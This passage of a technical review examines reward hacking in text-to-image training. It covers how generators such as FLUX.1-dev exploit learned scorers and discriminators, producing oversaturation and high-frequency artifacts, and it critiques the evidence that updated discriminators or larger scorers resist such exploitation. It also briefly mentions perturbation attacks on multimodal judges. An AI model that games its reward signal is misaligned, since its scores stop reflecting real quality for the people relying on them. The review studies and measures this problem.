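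Raters preferred the aesthetics of these images to those of the untrained generator's images 72.4% of the time, and quality and prompt matching also improved. PickScore rose only from 21.70 to 21.90. Raters also preferred these images in more than 70% of comparisons with a generator fine-tuned directly on reference pictures, so access to better pictures can't fully explain the improvement.

A discriminator rewards resemblance to whatever references it is given. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references, the generator moved towards an anime style. Even with ordinary references, the discriminator can learn Qwen-Image's quirks along with its strengths. Its training also assumes that every reference is better than every generated image, which becomes less true as the generator improves.

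In *FAIL*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether the updates matter. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on 13,000 reference pictures from a Google image generator, then continued training with two kinds of reward. One was a scorer trained once to prefer the references to FLUX's images and then frozen. The other was a discriminator with the same architecture that kept learning. Both runs in the table followed the reward gradient. UniGen-Bench measures how well images follow their prompts.

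| Training | Steps | UniGen-Bench | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the references only | – | 58.22 | 9.28 |
| Frozen scorer | 50 | 59.76 | 10.18 |
| Frozen scorer | 400 | 57.97 | 8.90 |
| Updated discriminator | 400 | 62.17 | 10.82 |
| Updated discriminator | 800 | 63.38 | 11.17 |

With the frozen scorer, the images improved for a while and then got worse, even though the reward kept rising. They were still improving after 800 steps with the discriminator. The frozen scorer was weak and trained on few examples, so the images might have kept improving for longer with a better frozen scorer.

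### When the generator fools the discriminator

A discriminator is also a neural network, and its training doesn't prevent it from relying on non-robust features, such as a faint decoder texture in the reference pictures. The generator can then raise its reward by imitating that texture. Updating the discriminator helps only if the updates correct such errors faster than the generator exploits them.

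In the FAIL experiments, Ma, Li and colleagues tried DINOv3, the language model Qwen3-VL and FLUX itself as discriminators, each with a small added output. When the generator followed the discriminator's gradient, DINOv3 gave the worst results, with an HPSv3 score of 10.28 compared with 12.35 for FLUX. The researchers suspect that a smaller network's gradients are easier to exploit, but DINOv3 also doesn't receive the prompt, which could explain the gap without any exploitation. The FLUX discriminator takes latents as input, as does the proxy scorer that removed the noise from training on ImageReward.

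When the generator learned only from the discriminator's outputs, the choice mattered much less, with HPSv3 scores between 11.30 and 11.41. This seems to be an advantage of hiding the gradient, but the outputs-only version collapsed after about 450 steps, while the version that used the gradient was still improving at 2,000. Excluding the images that had drifted furthest from the original generator let the outputs-only version reach 800 steps without collapsing. Hiding the gradient evidently doesn't make a discriminator safe to optimise against indefinitely.

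In Adv-GRPO, the generated images scored higher than the reference images throughout training. If those scores came from the updated scorer, then updating it never closed the gap, and by Mao and colleagues' own rule that gap was a sign of reward hacking. Human ratings still improved, so a discriminator may be useful even while the generator is partly exploiting its errors.

### Do larger scorers help?

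Scorers built on large vision-language models predict human choices better, as HPSv3 showed by training the same scorer on different backbones. On HPSv3's own test set, the version built on CLIP agreed with people 63.5% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL version and 76.9% for the 7-billion-parameter one. On the other three test sets, the smaller Qwen2-VL version did slightly worse than the CLIP version, so a vision-language model isn't automatically better.

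None of these accuracy figures measures robustness. Ma, Shui and colleagues say that HPSv3 leads to less reward hacking, but their evidence is a set of sample images. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DanceGRPO for 300 steps, once for each of four scorers. Training on HPSv2 added pointless ornaments, spots of light, and objects the prompt hadn't mentioned, while training on HPSv3 added far fewer. They didn't count these flaws or have people rate the images.

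When Ma, Li and colleagues optimised FLUX.1-dev for HPSv3 alone by following the scorer's gradient, the images became oversaturated and developed "unnatural high-frequency artifacts". Adding the FAIL discriminator to the reward largely removed both problems in their samples. The table gives the scores, including those from DPG-Bench (another test of prompt following) and the scorer UnifiedReward.

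| Training | UniGen-Bench | DPG-Bench | HPSv3 | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 51.84 | 76.74 | 8.71 | 3.297 |
| Fine-tuning on the references only | 58.22 | 80.34 | 9.28 | 3.306 |
| HPSv3 alone | 58.50 | 82.15 | 12.21 | 3.425 |
| Discriminator alone | 62.17 | 84.14 | 10.82 | 3.394 |
| HPSv3 and discriminator | 60.88 | 84.49 | 12.94 | 3.483 |

When Ma, Li and colleagues optimised HPSv3 alone, scores on both prompt-following benchmarks were lower than with the discriminator, but no lower than those of the original or fine-tuned generator. The table therefore doesn't support their claim that prompt following degraded significantly. The evidence of reward hacking is in the pictures, which nobody formally rated. UnifiedReward didn't reveal the problem either, since its score rose along with HPSv3's.

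The combined run reached a higher HPSv3 score than training on HPSv3 alone, and its images lacked the obvious noise. So an HPSv3 score this high doesn't require high-frequency artifacts. They may appear because following the gradient leads to them first.

The two findings about HPSv3 are compatible because they come from different settings. HPSv3 was harder to exploit than HPSv2 under DanceGRPO, which uses only scores and ran for a short time on an old generator. The FLUX run used the gradient, and optimising against HPSv3 there produced noise. HPSv3's larger input may also expose it to fine patterns. Its training images were resized to 448 pixels, twice the width that the older scorers use. The FLUX images were 512 pixels wide, so shrinking them to 448 would remove very little of the noise.

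In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim for larger scorers. They trained scorers with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters. Each scorer is shown a generated image and a good reference image for the same prompt, and is asked whether the generated one is better. The reward is the probability that it answers "yes". ArtifactReward also bases its score on yes-or-no probabilities. Wu, Gao and colleagues then used ReFL to train generators by following the scorer's gradient.

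In one study, rewards from the large scorers still varied widely late in training, which the researchers take as proof that these scorers resist hacking. With the small scorers, nearly all images ended up with similar rewards, which they interpret as the generator collapsing into one type of high-scoring picture.

Variation in the reward is a poor measure of resistance. A probability can't exceed 1, so once nearly every image scores close to 1, the rewards hardly vary, whether the images are excellent or just fool the scorer. A larger scorer's rewards may vary more because the generator's images don't yet score close to 1. Random errors in the scorer would also add variation. Wu, Gao and colleagues didn't attack their scorers with small perturbations.

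Their human evaluations are more convincing. People checked whether the images contained the key elements of each prompt. For the generator Seedream 3.0, the score rose from 74.1 out of 100 without a scorer to 75.3 with the 2-billion-parameter scorer and 84.8 with the 26-billion-parameter one. For FLUX.1-dev, it rose from 67.0 to 72.4 and 73.6, so the larger scorer added little. A larger scorer can therefore lead to images that follow the prompt better, but these figures don't measure noise or other visual flaws.

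Only the attacks on multimodal judges compared model sizes under a fixed perturbation budget. The larger Qwen model's scores changed less than the smaller one's, but nobody optimised perturbations against the larger model itself, which might be just as easy to fool directly.
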